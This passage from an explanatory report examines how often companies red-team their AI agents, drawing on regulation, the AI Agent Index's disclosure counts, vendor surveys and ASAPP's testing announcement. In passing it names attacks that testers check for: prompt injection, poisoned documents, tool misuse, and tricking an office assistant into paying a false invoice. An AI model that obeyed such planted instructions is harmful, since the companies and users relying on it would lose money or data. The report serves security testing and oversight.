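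The guidance gives no interval for any of this. An annual test would arguably count as regular, even if the company changed its model a month after each one. But the guidance also recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages, and using evaluations to decide when to expand or reduce them. That suggests testing in response to events rather than on fixed dates, because each increase in an agent's freedom needs new evidence. Ignoring these recommendations does not in itself break the law.

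The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is written for companies that provide models. Evaluating a model doesn't test the tools, permissions and approval steps that the owner of an office assistant sets up around it. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, but an auditor can examine a company's records and procedures without attacking an agent the way a red team does. Complying with the code or the Illinois requirement therefore wouldn't by itself show that anyone had tried to get the assistant to pay a false invoice.

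Insurers may have more influence on some companies. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed senior security executives at 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Of these, 44% said their cyber insurer requires proof that their AI systems have been penetration-tested, while 52% had no such requirement and the rest weren't sure. Pentera sells security-testing software, so it benefits if companies believe insurers expect such tests. The question also didn't cover how often insurers want proof, or whether testing a chatbot would be enough.

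### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure. It documents 30 widely used agents from public sources, as of 31 December 2025. The agents include chat assistants such as ChatGPT Agent, browser agents such as Perplexity Comet, and platforms for companies to build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

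| What the developer discloses | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Any internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not only for its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the model alone doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

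According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent. Business platforms disclose the least. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety fields they checked on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Anyone building something like the office assistant would probably use a business platform.

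A company can test an agent without publishing anything about it. Microsoft didn't name the agents its red team attacked, so someone looking up one of those products might find no sign of the work. Companies may also keep results private because publishing them would help attackers. The Index allows for this by recording "None found" when its researchers found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed that something was absent.

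The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The Index may therefore be missing some tests. But a buyer can't assume that an undisclosed test took place, and can't judge its quality if it did.

For its agent builder, HubSpot reports that an outside firm, PacketLabs, carried out a penetration test, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Buyers therefore cannot tell whether the testers tried to plant instructions in a document that an agent would read.

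The Index also can't show how often developers test. Its eight safety fields, listed in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, cover guardrails, isolation, risk evaluation, safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents, but none records the number or dates of tests. A developer that tested once before launch could have the same entry as one that tests every week. The 18 bug bounties and reporting schemes may be open all year, but they show only that outsiders can report weaknesses, not that anyone is looking for them.

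The Index doesn't yet show a trend either. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers shared plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. But the second (2025) edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different inclusion rules, so a change in the percentages might only reflect the new selection. It appears to be the latest edition, and some of its 30 agents have probably changed since.

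### What surveys of companies show

Surveys can reach companies that publish nothing, but most available surveys come from firms that sell security products. Survey results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* covers agents most directly. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, surveyed 164 security and data leaders worldwide in August and September 2025. When asked "Which agent security capabilities does your organization currently have in place?", 19% selected red-teaming.

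The 19% who chose red-teaming are a share of all respondents to the survey, including the 46% who hadn't started using agents. If they all came from the other 54%, they would make up about 35% of companies with agents. The share of those companies that had tested their agents could be anywhere below that, because a company can have a red team before it has an agent, and a red team may not have tested the company's agents yet.

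The sample is also small, and NeuralTrust's report doesn't describe choosing respondents at random. Even a random sample of this size would give a 95% interval of about 13% to 25% around the 19% figure.

According to NeuralTrust's summary, 72% of enterprises have implemented or are scaling AI agents. In the detailed results, 10% have fully deployed agents, 4% are scaling them across departments and 40% are running pilots, which adds up to only 54% even with the pilots included. The detailed figures are safer to use, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with the rest of the report.

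Pentera's December 2025 survey produced much higher figures. Pentera asked "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?", and 52% of respondents included their "AI ecosystem". It also asked which AI-related threats companies tested in their "red teaming or offensive security program", and only 4% had added none.

The gap between 52% and 96% comes partly from which tests the second question covers. The most common answer, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated content. These tests send false messages to employees and needn't involve the company's own AI. Prompt injection or manipulation of a language model, chosen by 68%, is more relevant but could mean a few hostile questions to a chatbot. Oddly, more companies test for prompt injection than have testers target their AI systems. Some may test for it outside formal penetration tests, or respondents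 may have understood the two questions differently.

Neither survey reports how often agents are tested. Pentera reports that 80% of companies with quarterly penetration tests were somewhat or very confident in their AI security, compared with 71% of those with annual tests. Those tests cover the company in general, and the percentages measure confidence, not security. A larger security team might also explain both the more frequent testing and the greater confidence.

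HackerOne's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* reports a survey of 303 security leaders in January and February 2026. Almost all their organisations ran more AI or machine-learning systems than a year earlier, but fewer formally tested most of those systems. This suggests that testing isn't keeping up with adoption, though HackerOne sells security testing. The survey question covered every kind of AI system, including ones with no tools or permissions, and the results give no separate figure for agents.

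The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 practitioners in 2026 and found that 61% use AI in red-team work. This figure covers people who attack with AI, whatever their target, so it doesn't measure how often agentic systems are red-teamed. Someone who uses a language model to write a phishing email would count, even if their company had no agents to test.

ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, has announced that it has added what it calls Continuous Red Teaming, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. The company uses the testing tool Promptfoo to check for more than 50 types of vulnerability, and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The tests include poisoned documents, leaks of personal data between sessions, and misuse of tools.

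This would combine continuous testing with testing triggered by events, and it covers more than the model's replies. But the claim comes from the company selling the system, and the announcement includes no success rates, number of attempts or independent check. Automated graders score the tests, so the results could contain the judging errors described earlier. A customer could ask ASAPP for the dates and versions of its last few tests, the attacks it used and the results for each kind of harm.

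### Four claims that companies can make

"We red-team our agents" could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| The company has tested an agent | The date and scope of one test | 19% of respondents to NeuralTrust had red-teaming in place; 52% of respondents to Pentera directed testers at AI systems of any kind |
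| It tests repeatedly | Results for successive versions of the same agent | Announcements such as ASAPP's, but no survey figure |
| It tests the whole stack | Attacks that pass through the real tools, memory, orchestrator and approval steps | No survey figure |
| It publishes results | A public report with methods and success rates | Developers of 5 of 30 agents in the Index disclose some internal safety results |

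Any one of these claims can be true of a company when the others are false. A company might test the office assistant's model after every update and publish the results, but never test the orchestrator by sending it a false report. Another might attack its whole system every month without publishing the results.

No representative figure appears to exist for how often companies red-team their agents. The surveys covered different populations and topics, so averaging their percentages would be meaningless. A better survey would sample companies that already run agents and record how many times in the past year someone carried out an authorised attack on an agent with its real tools and permissions. It would also record what prompted the last test and whether anyone repeated it after a fix.

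### Skills, access and cost

Pentera asked companies for their two biggest barriers to securing AI systems. Half cited a lack of internal expertise, 48% cited limited visibility into where the company uses AI, 36% a lack of dedicated tools, and 30% unclear testing methods. Only 17% cited budget.

Lack of expertise is a plausible reason for infrequent testing, because a tester needs to understand both ordinary security and how language models respond to text. Limited visibility also matters, since a team can't test an agent it doesn't know about. But the question was about AI security in general, so the answers don't show why companies skip or delay tests of agents.

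The low figure for budget also doesn't mean that repeated testing is cheap. Respondents could choose only two barriers, and a company that doesn't know how to test its agents doesn't yet know what the tests would cost. The companies surveyed were large, with an average penetration-testing budget of about $300,000 a year for all their systems, so a business with 50 employees might answer very differently.

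Thorough human testing is hard to repeat often. SnailSploit's most complete assessment takes three to four weeks, so running it after each of 12 monthly releases would take 36 to 48 weeks a year. A company is more likely to use automated tests for most releases and save human testers for major changes.

Lack of access to third-party components may be harder to fix with money. Staufer and colleagues point out that different companies often control the model, the platform, the tools and the final deployment. The platform's developer can't foresee every use, and the company using it can't inspect the underlying model, so neither can easily test the whole system. According to the six-agency guidance, compromised third-party components can also be very hard to detect because agentic systems are opaque.

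The company that owns the office assistant may not have permission to attack the live supplier-lookup tool, which belongs to another company. It can ask the tool's owner for a test copy and for notice of changes. If it gets neither, it can still replace the tool with a simulator that returns hostile answers, although this won't show how easily an attacker could compromise the real tool.
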